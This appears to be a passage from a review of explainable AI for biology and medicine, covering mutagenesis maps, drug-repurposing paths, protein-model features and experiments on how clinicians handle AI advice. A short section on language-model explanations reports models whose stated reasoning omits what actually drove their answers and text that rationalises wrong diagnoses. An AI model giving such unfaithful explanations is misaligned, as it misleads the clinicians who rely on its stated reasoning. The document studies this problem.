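Most of the human genome does not code for proteins, but parts of it control when genes switch on. Models now predict this activity from the DNA sequence alone. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's current model, which takes a million bases of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along them, some for each base. A biologist who sees a predicted peak of activity will want to know which bases produced it.

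The most direct way to find out is in silico mutagenesis, which Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face* lists among the model's built-in functions. The software replaces one base with each of the three alternatives in turn, records the new predictions, then restores the base and moves on to the next. A common score for a position is the original prediction minus the average of the three new ones. The table shows an invented stretch of DNA for which the original prediction is 10.

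| Base | Changed to A | Changed to C | Changed to G | Changed to T | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4 | 5 | – | 6 | 5 |
| A | – | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| T | 5 | 6 | 4 | – | 5 |
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 10.1 | – | 9.9 | 10 | 0 |

The screen shows each base as a letter whose height reflects how much changing that base lowers the prediction, so GATA stands out and the C disappears. If changing a base raises the prediction, its letter hangs below the line. Many biologists would recognise GATA as the sequence that a family of proteins binds in developing blood cells. This display is easier to check than a heatmap on a radiograph because the tall letters spell a sequence that a biologist can look up and then alter in real cells.

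A base with a short letter may still matter. If the sequence contains two GATA sites and either is enough, breaking one hardly changes the prediction, so both sites get short letters. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) therefore calls these drawings a first-order view. Testing every pair of changes would reveal the backup site, but for 170 bases that takes about 129,000 predictions, compared with the 510 needed for single changes.

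Gradient methods are much faster because they estimate the effect of every base in a single pass. However, a gradient describes what would happen if an A became very slightly more like a G, which is impossible in DNA. According to the review, this adds noise to the picture.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stricter evaluation of these methods, tested whether the tall letters affect the model's prediction. It masked bases in order of height and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. In silico mutagenesis and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank sequence to the real one, did relatively well, but no method was consistently best. The methods did worse on tasks where the overall mix of bases may have been enough to predict the answer. In such a task, no short pattern of bases explains the prediction, though the tallest letters may still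 seem to form one.

AlphaGenome's developers compared its predictions with known biology at TAL1, a gene that causes a form of leukaemia when it is too active. For one mutation found in patients, the model predicted higher TAL1 activity and, as experiments had found, more of the chemical marks of active DNA at the mutation site. The developers used predictions for a type of blood progenitor cell, the closest available match to the cells where the leukaemia starts. Biologists studying rarer tissues may have to accept a much poorer match.

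Other teams have used AlphaGenome alongside their own experiments. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026) applied in silico mutagenesis to 170 bases around each variant, the length of the DNA fragments that the researchers tested in lung cells. Because AlphaGenome predicts small effects even when nothing changes, they kept only effects more extreme than 99% of those for common variants. Without a cut-off, a drawing scaled to its tallest letter could make noise look like a binding site. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* (2026) also combines predictions with laboratory tests, for variants near a blood-group gene.

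These experiments check whether the model is right, but no study seems to have examined whether the letters help a biologist notice the model's mistakes.

### Paths from a drug to a disease

Drug repurposing means finding new uses for existing drugs. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduced TxGNN, a model that ranks 7,957 drugs for each of 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. TxGNN learns from a knowledge graph, a network of about 124,000 nodes, such as drugs, genes and diseases, connected by eight million links.

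The accompanying interface, TxGNN Explorer, explains a prediction by showing a path through this network. For a rare disorder in which the body retains too much water, the model ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs. The path runs from the disease to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene NPR1, which the drug acts on. A pharmacologist can look up each link in the literature.

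To choose the links, a method called GraphMask learns which ones the model can do without. It removes as many as possible while keeping the new prediction *p̂* close to the original *p*, roughly

minimise the number of links kept, subject to (*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *β*,

where *β* is the permitted change. Each link gets an importance score from 0 to 1, and a slider on the screen hides links below a chosen score. Huang and colleagues checked the scores by deleting links. With only the 15% that scored above 0.5, the model was almost as accurate as before, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.886 instead of 0.890. With only the other 85%, the figure fell to 0.628.

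This is good evidence that the model uses the links it displays, but a path can reflect the model accurately without describing how a drug works. The links have no direction, so a path that connects a drug to a disease through a gene may not show whether the drug would help or harm. For Kleefstra syndrome, a disorder of brain development, TxGNN ranked the sleeping pill zolpidem first, which seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. Huang and colleagues defend it with reports that zolpidem sometimes has the opposite effect, temporarily waking patients with severe brain injuries. Those reports, which they describe as anecdotes and some clinical studies, make the idea worth testing, whereas the path alone would have fitted a harmful drug just as well.

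TxGNN Explorer is one of the few tools whose developers tested experts on predictions with known answers. Twelve clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists judged 16 predictions, 12 of them right and four wrong. Huang and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by 46% and confidence by 49%.

These percentages match those from an earlier evaluation of DrugExplorer, the tool's predecessor. The number of participants, their average age and the mix of right and wrong predictions also match, so the two evaluations are almost certainly the same experiment. It compared four displays, with each expert judging four predictions per display. The counts of correct judgements below are calculated from the average accuracies.

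| Display | Correct judgements | Seconds per prediction | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence score alone | 26 of 48 | 18 | 2.4 |
| With important neighbours of the drug and disease | 26 of 48 | 93 | 2.7 |
| With the relevant part of the network | 32 of 48 | 92 | 3.2 |
| With paths | 38 of 48 | 58 | 3.5 |

The 46% is a relative increase, from 54% correct to 79%. Three-quarters of the predictions were right, so someone who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. The experts did much worse than that with the confidence score alone, which means they rejected many correct predictions. Seeing the paths may simply have made them accept more predictions.

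If the wrong predictions were spread evenly across the displays, experts judged 12 of them with paths on the screen. They made ten mistakes in total with paths, so they could have caught anywhere from two to all 12 of the wrong predictions. Huang and colleagues write that experts identified failures better with paths, but the combined accuracy cannot show this. The results do show that the form of an explanation matters, since the list of important neighbours took five times as long to read as the plain score and did not improve accuracy.

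In interviews, the experts said they relied mainly on their own knowledge and used the paths to check it. They treated a direct link from the drug through one protein to the disease as strong evidence, and a link through shared anatomy as little more than a coincidence. Some found parts of the drawings confusing. For example, a thick line marks a link that is important to the model's output, but a reader can easily mistake it for a strong biological effect.

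DrugExplorer also lets users compare drugs. In its main table, each column is a drug, each row is a type of path, such as drug–protein–disease, and each cell shows the number of such paths. Users can hide the types they find unconvincing and see which drugs still have support. A t-SNE map of the drugs appears next to the table and has the same drawbacks as other t-SNE maps.

Later tools add other kinds of evidence. molIEreVIS breaks a candidate's overall score into contributions from genetics, gene activity, proteins and published papers, and shows how the evidence changes at each step of the calculation. In one example, evidence against a link between a drug mechanism and psoriasis was small in the raw gene-activity data, but the step that puts all sources on a common scale inflated it until it nearly cancelled the evidence in favour. Users who saw only the final score would have missed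 this distortion. Users can also switch a source off, which helps when a drug is too new to have many publications.

Alnouri and colleagues watched three company researchers use the tool for 70 minutes each. All three thought it would be a valuable addition to their work. One was reassured to see a mechanism's existing use near the top of the ranking, a sensible check because the answer was already known. The study did not measure whether anyone noticed a wrong candidate.

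*HypoChainer* (2025) adds a language model that helps the researcher write a hypothesis as a chain of steps and compare it with the network. In its case study, a specialist in drug mechanisms noticed a discrepancy, revised the chain and asked the language model to assess the new version. This shows how an expert might use the tool to question an idea, but one example is not enough to estimate an error rate.

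*Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* (2026) tests paths without human readers by comparing them with 464 drug mechanisms documented by experts. The comparison can expose paths that contradict accepted biology, but it may also penalise new paths, which are what drug researchers are looking for. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026) proposes that developers report agreement with existing knowledge separately from the results of new experiments, though this proposal has not yet been tested.

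### Browsing the features inside a model

Letters and paths explain a single prediction, but some researchers want to know what a model has learned in general, hoping it has found biology that people have missed. A protein language model such as Meta's ESM-2 learns by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of protein sequences. It represents each amino acid as a list of numbers, but each number usually responds to several unrelated things.

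A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. If *h* is the model's list, *f* the longer one and *ĥ* the attempt to rebuild *h* from *f*, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ₖ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few entries at a time, with *λ* setting the strength of the second. Each entry is called a feature and ideally responds to one thing, such as a zinc-binding site in a protein.

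The features have no names at first. InterPLM, an interactive viewer for ESM-2, lets a biologist open a feature, see the proteins that activate it most, and find the amino acids responsible in the sequence and the 3D structure. A similar viewer for Evo 2, the Arc Institute's 2025 model of DNA, draws features as tracks along a genome beside the known genes.

Software matches a feature to known biology by comparing the places where the feature is active with existing annotations. Suppose a feature is active at 50 amino acids, and 40 of them are among the 100 that lie in annotated zinc-binding sites. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.53. If the score is high enough, the viewer can label the feature "zinc binding".

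Some matches between features and known protein patterns will occur by chance. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) describes 2,309 features extracted from ESM-2, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025) puts the number of short protein patterns in the main curated database at about 350. Comparing every feature with every pattern gives about 808,000 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 matched by chance, about 80 features would be mislabelled, so a match should also hold in proteins that weren't used to find it.

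A feature's label may be wrong even if the match holds in new proteins. Zinc-binding sites often contain pairs of the amino acid cysteine, so a feature that responds to any such pair would score fairly well as a zinc-binding feature. A biologist can test this by looking at proteins that have the pairs but bind no zinc. If the feature is active there too, the label is wrong. Similarly, a biologist can test a DNA feature that seems to recognise viral genes in a bacterium by shuffling the sequence while keeping the same mix of bases. If the feature stays active, it is responding to the mix rather than the genes.

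Activity in an unexpected place is harder to interpret because the annotations are incomplete. The feature may mark a zinc-binding site that nobody has recorded, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Even when a feature is named correctly, the model may not use it. *From conservation scores to language models* makes the same point about attention weights in protein models. In some parts of these models, up to 63% of the strongest weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance, yet the model may not rely on the structure for its predictions. The direct test is to switch the feature off inside the model and see whether the predictions that should depend on it get worse.

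*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) shows how the method can lead to an experiment. The researchers looked for features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Some features marked amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, which is a useful check, while others marked amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. Replacing one of these and measuring the nanobody's melting temperature would show whether it affects stability.

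Experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant, and the researchers suggest that a viewer like InterPLM would speed this up. It is unknown whether it would also make the labels more accurate. A study could test this directly by swapping some labels in a viewer and counting how many swaps biologists notice, but no one seems to have tried it.

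## When the AI's advice appears and what the expert must do first

Unlike biologists, most clinicians can't wait for an experiment, so their best chance of catching an error in the AI's advice comes when they first see it. Designers choose when the advice appears and what the clinician has to do before accepting it. Two products with the same model and heatmap could therefore lead to different decisions.

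### Four ways to time the advice

Suppose a model wrongly flags a pneumothorax because a skin fold on the radiograph looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. A radiologist could receive this advice in four ways.

The simplest option is to show the AI's advice at once. The radiologist opens the image, sees "pneumothorax" beside it, and looks for the edge of the lung. This is fast, but it encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist looking for a line that confirms the diagnosis may mistake a skin fold for the lung's edge. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. They trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.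 The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that wrong recommendations made clinicians' decisions substantially worse.

The software can instead require an independent judgement before it shows the AI's advice. A radiologist who records "no pneumothorax" and then sees that the AI disagrees has a reason to look again. Radiologists are then anchored to their own answer, which protects against bad advice but can also make them reject good advice. This step adds time to every case, including the many where the radiologist and the AI agree, and a hurried radiologist can defeat it by entering any answer to see the AI's. It also leaves a record of what the radiologist thought beforehand, which may matter in a lawsuit.

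Showing the AI's advice only on request saves that time. The radiologist reads the image alone and clicks for the AI's opinion when in doubt, so the advice can't anchor the reading of an easy case. But a radiologist who confidently overlooks a pneumothorax will never ask for it. Radiologists also see the advice when their own judgement is weakest, which is when a wrong answer is hardest to reject.

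In the last arrangement, the AI checks the radiologist's completed report and points out where its own findings differ. The first reading is as independent as when the software requires a judgement before showing its advice, and the radiologist spends no extra time on cases where the two agree. However, the AI saves no work during the first reading, and the radiologist may have to study the image again to resolve a difference. No arrangement helps when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no difference to show.

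### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a design step that makes a person think about a case before accepting the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the meal's carbohydrate content. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In one forcing design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion. In another they saw it only on request, and in a third they had to wait for it.

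People followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than with designs that showed a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a hospital that chose between products by staff preference would tend to reject the safer one. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

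The participants were not clinicians, and little depended on their choices. In a clinic, whether forcing is worth the time would depend on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong in one case out of 20, a 30-second delay on every case adds ten minutes for each error the clinician might catch. Staff would probably resent the delay long before they saw the benefit.

### AI help during or after the scoring of sleep

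Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared two of the four arrangements with professional users. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity, and doctors count them to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Eight experienced scorers marked arousals in about three hours of sleep recordings from each of four patients. For two patients, the AI's suggestions were on the screen from the start. For the other two, the scorers first marked the whole recording alone and then went through it again with the suggestions. In each arrangement, one recording showed only the suggestions, and the other also showed the AI's confidence at each moment and attributions for each suggested arousal.

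The researchers deliberately set the AI to suggest too many arousals, assuming that scorers would discard the false ones. The software dropped any suggestion that the scorer did not accept, so discarding took no effort. The table shows the results for the two recordings that the scorers first marked alone. The reference is a consensus of the scorers' unaided marks and the hospital's original ones. The averages come from the individual results.

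| | Scorers alone | Scorers after the AI check | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousals found, out of 76 | 51 | 64 | 73 |
| Marks outside the consensus | 56 | 90 | 137 |
| F1 score | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The check helped the scorers recover half of the arousals they had missed, but they also added so many doubtful marks that the F1 score did not change. It also made the scorers more alike. The F1 score of the scorer who had done best alone fell from 0.70 to 0.61. Another scorer, who had marked very few arousals alone, rose from 0.56 to 0.62 by finding 65 arousals instead of 35, while their marks outside the consensus increased from 13 to 67. These experts accepted a lot of questionable advice even though they had first finished the work independently.

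Some of that advice may have been right. The consensus includes the scorers' own unaided marks, so it favours them, and an arousal that only the AI noticed counts as an error. The scorers also agreed with one another barely more than chance (0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Scorers with AI help matched the hospital's original marks significantly better than scorers alone did. But the AI had learned from that hospital's marks, so the scorers may only have adopted the hospital's style.

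Kraft and colleagues report that the later check produced more accurate counts than help from the start. During the check, adding the confidence display and attributions improved the marking of individual arousals by about 30% compared with suggestions alone. However, each combination used a different patient's recording, so differences between patients could explain part of either result. Help from the start was faster, and most scorers preferred it, just as people in the meal study preferred the less demanding arrangement.

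### Glances between the advice and the image

Eye tracking records where a person looks, which can show whether they went back to the evidence before deciding. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking with 56 medical students and doctors in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Each participant judged whether each of 24 chest radiographs showed a pleural effusion, with the AI's answer on screen from the start. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves and made six of the 24 wrong.

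Half of the participants also had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card that named a region to check and a sign to look for there, such as blunting of the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. The card had no heatmap or confidence score, so participants had to look at the radiograph to use it.

| When the advice was wrong | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between advice and image, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
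| Seconds spent looking at the image | 4.26 | 5.12 |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Participants with the button looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often, and the difference was larger when the advice was wrong. They also looked at the image for longer, but only because they took longer overall; the image's share of their time did not change. Han and colleagues acknowledge that more glances can mean uncertainty as well as checking.

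The evidence that the card helped anyone reject wrong advice is much weaker. The last row shows about 95 rejections in 168 readings compared with 86, and the researchers do not treat this as an improvement in diagnosis. The right answers came from software-extracted NIH labels, so some "wrong" advice may have been correct.

When the advice was wrong, participants with the button checked it in only 37.5% of cases, by zooming in, inspecting part of the image closely or opening the card. They rejected the wrong advice about two-thirds of the time when they checked and half the time when they did not. Checking may have caused the difference, or participants may have checked the cases they already doubted.

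### What stopped dangerous sepsis treatment

In a more realistic experiment, intensive care physicians rejected most of the dangerous advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the physicians looked, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what they did.

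The researchers set up a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis.

1. The physician examined the patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.
2. A large screen showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, including the most important inputs and the predicted effect on mortality.
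3. The physician confirmed or changed the prescription.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers invented the advice and, for two of the six patients, made it dangerous by setting extreme doses. Physicians stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the dangerous ones, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Physicians wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing dangerous advice.

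The eye tracker worked for 19 of the physicians. On average they fixed their gaze on the AI screen 962 times when the advice was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommended doses. They looked at the explanations only slightly more often (94 times compared with 75), a difference that the study was too small to confirm. They did not look back at the chart or monitor more often. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

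Their own prescriptions probably stopped them. The physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out without further reading. The experiment can't confirm this, because every physician prescribed first. It is also a poor test of explanations, since the researchers showed the same explanations for a given patient whether the recommended doses were safe or dangerous, and studying them closely would not have helped a physician tell the difference.

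Stopping the advice did not always mean ignoring it. The researchers measured the influence of advice on a dose as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose),

which is 0 for a physician who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its dose. If a physician first chooses 0.10 units of noradrenaline, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.08 / 0.40, or 0.2. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and dangerous advice. Because the dangerous doses were further away, noradrenaline prescriptions moved by more after dangerous advice (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average) than after safe advice (0.01). A first judgement helped these physicians to recognise a dangerous dose, but it did not make them immune to its pull.

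The nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about one dangerous recommendation. Two physicians, both junior, gave way and let the treatment go ahead.

### Recovery data that physicians did not use

People can also keep believing wrong advice after seeing direct evidence against it. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks. In two experiments, each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

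The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
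| Useful drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and believed it worked better for them. They also thought the useless drug worked. In the first experiment, how reliable they considered the AI did not predict how closely they followed its labels, so stated trust again did not match reliance.

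The advice affected the evidence the doctors collected. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Six or seven went untreated, and four or five of those recovered. Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, but 16 recoveries are easier to remember than four or five. Among the "less sensitive" patients, the doctor saw only about eight recoveries after treatment, because fewer of them got the drug.

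Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable for an unknown disease, and that real doctors would know much more about each patient. These points justify the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The researchers mention asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the advice, but they did not test this. It would probably have helped little here, because only the label distinguished one patient from another. A running table of recoveries with and without the drug might have helped more.

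### What has to be true for a person to check

These doctors had all the evidence they needed, but they saw it one patient at a time and would have had to keep four tallies in their heads to use it. People can check advice only if they can see the evidence in a form they can compare with it. Checking also has to take little effort, because clinicians repeat it on every case and most of the advice is right. The evidence card met both conditions, yet participants ignored it in most cases where it would have mattered. Something also has to prompt the check, as the physicians' own prescriptions seem to have done in the sepsis experiment.

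An interface could combine all three by asking for a quick first answer, showing nothing when the AI's answer matches, and otherwise pointing to the part of the image that would settle the question. None of these experiments tested that combination. In the invented set of 100 cases described earlier, the reader and the AI disagree on 40, so the software would interrupt the reader 40 times to draw attention to only ten AI errors. If each case has only two possible answers, the reader and the AI would agree on the five cases they both get wrong, so the software would not prompt the reader to look again.

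## Text explanations and source links from language models

A language model can explain its diagnosis in ordinary sentences. Given a chest radiograph, it might write that the patient has a pneumothorax because a thin white line runs along the chest wall with no lung markings beyond it. Like a concept-based explanation, this names a sign that a radiologist can look for. But the model produces the explanation in the same way as the diagnosis, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text given everything before it.

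The order of the two parts matters. A model that states its diagnosis first generates its output with probability

P(answer | case) × P(explanation | case, answer).

The answer is already fixed when the explanation begins, so a model that has written "pneumothorax" will tend to continue with signs of pneumothorax, whether or not the image contains them. Syed Faizan suspected the same sequence behind the heatmaps of vision-language models. Developers can instead ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, a technique called chain of thought:

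P(reasoning | case) × P(answer | case, reasoning).

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning can change the answer and often improves it, but it may leave out what most influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and the pattern almost never appeared in their explanations.

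An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated the reasoning of MedGemma and LLaVA-Med close to the top of the scale for factual accuracy, whether or not the diagnosis was right. The researchers think that getting the diagnosis right depended mainly on how well a model recognised what was in the image. A doctor who checked only the medical facts in the text would have found little wrong with it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

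### Radiologists with three kinds of text

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases in late 2025. For each case, they had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others saw one of three outputs from an early 2024 version of GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

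| Output | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The last column has ranges because the researchers separated wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation from those with a faulty one. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists.

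Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the list, but not the comparison with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often in both of those conditions. The 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis must have come largely from GPT-4 being right on one more case out of 20 with the reasoning prompt, and from radiologists following its correct diagnoses somewhat more often. They followed these correct diagnoses just as readily when the explanation was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), which is not what one would expect if they were judging the diagnosis by its reasoning.

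These rates come from very few errors, as GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the bare diagnosis and seven with the list. The errors were not all on the same cases, so the researchers separately analysed cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Readers' accuracy in these cases was 90% with the diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, compared with 78% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The percentages imply that only eight cases qualified. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4's advice must nearly always have been right, so this comparison can't show which output best helps readers reject bad advice. A regression on all 20 cases, adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

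The poor result for lists is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixating on one. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. But in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list, and radiologists still mostly chose the first. GPT-4 also ranked the diagnoses without calculating a probability for each, so unlike a conformal prediction set, the list had no stated probability of including the correct diagnosis.

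### Skin diagnosis by lay people and family doctors

A study of skin disease seems to show the opposite for doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the full numbers in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Participants saw a classifier's diagnosis and confidence, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or a short text by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

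The classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then sent GPT-4V the photograph with the classifier's label and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore could not describe how the classifier had reached its answer, and it gave reasons for the label even when the label was wrong.

In spring 2024, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten of them. The table shows by how many points each display raised or lowered people's accuracy.

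| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people follow the AI more often. At these rates, adding text to the diagnosis raises overall accuracy if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 42% of cases. The four displays did not differ statistically significantly in overall accuracy.

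Three dermatologists graded every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay participants did about 12 points better with text than with a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, the text seldom described a feature that was not there, but it often presented a doubtful one as a sign of disease. For an atypical but harmless mole that the classifier had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could see that the mole was lopsided and feel that they had checked the diagnosis.

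In summer 2024, 153 primary care doctors did a much harder task, typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph with no options to choose from. Their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only its diagnosis and confidence, and 17.7 points when it also gave a text explanation. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but the confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the text to 4.4 points better.

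Zewe also reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors, and Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient because wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. However, the doctors were right only about one time in nine without the AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen far. They saw about 380 wrong predictions. If their unaided accuracy on these cases was average, they would have known the right diagnosis in only about 44, spread over four displays. Their accuracy also would not have fallen if they had replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the AI's wrong ones.

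The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of them were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This measure has the same weakness, because it counts doctors as deferential even if they ignored the AI and found the cases it got wrong too hard. The AI's errors may well have been on the hardest images.

When doctors saw the AI's output before giving their own diagnosis, the share who counted as deferential rose by 19 percentage points with the text, more than with any other display. Final accuracy did not depend on the order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, as in the cognitive forcing designs.

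### Whether the two results conflict

Compared with a diagnosis alone, text explanations made radiologists 7.2 points more accurate and primary care doctors 8.1 points less accurate. The experiments do not clearly conflict, because the confidence intervals overlap. The interval for radiologists runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points better, and the one for primary care doctors extends to 4.4 points better, so a true benefit of two or three points would fit both results.

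The effects could still differ for reasons neither experiment tested. In the radiology experiment, asking the model for reasoning also changed its diagnosis, while every group in the skin study saw predictions from the same classifier. The radiologists could solve well over half of their cases unaided, so they could check the model's diagnosis against their own. They could also compare its reasoning with a written case history. The primary care doctors had only a photograph and a few bullet points written to support a given label.

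Neither study shows that text explanations helped anyone reject wrong advice more often than a bare diagnosis did, and they made lay people reject it less often. Both studies used versions of GPT-4 that newer models have since surpassed. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but their explanations for the remaining mistakes may be at least as persuasive.

### Links from a summary to the record

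Software that drafts discharge summaries or consultation notes can link each sentence to its source so that readers can check it. Clicking on "takes warfarin 5 mg daily" opens the relevant line of the record or plays the few seconds of the consultation in which the patient said so. Abridge, a US company that drafts notes from recorded consultations, offers such links. The record and the recording existed before the model wrote anything, so the model can't have generated them to fit the summary.

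Software can create the links by numbering the passages of the record, giving them to the model, and telling it to put the number of the relevant passage after each sentence. It can also let the model write freely, then use embeddings to find the passage closest in meaning to each sentence. The second method can link a sentence to a passage that contradicts it, because statements such as "the patient has chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain" share nearly all their words and may have similar embeddings. A doctor who opens the link will see the error, but the link may falsely reassure a doctor who doesn't open it.

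A working source link shows only that the cited passage exists. The reader has to open it to check whether the passage supports the model's sentence, and even a supporting passage can be out of date. A summary that lists warfarin as a current medication and links to a note from March will be wrong if another doctor stopped the drug in June.

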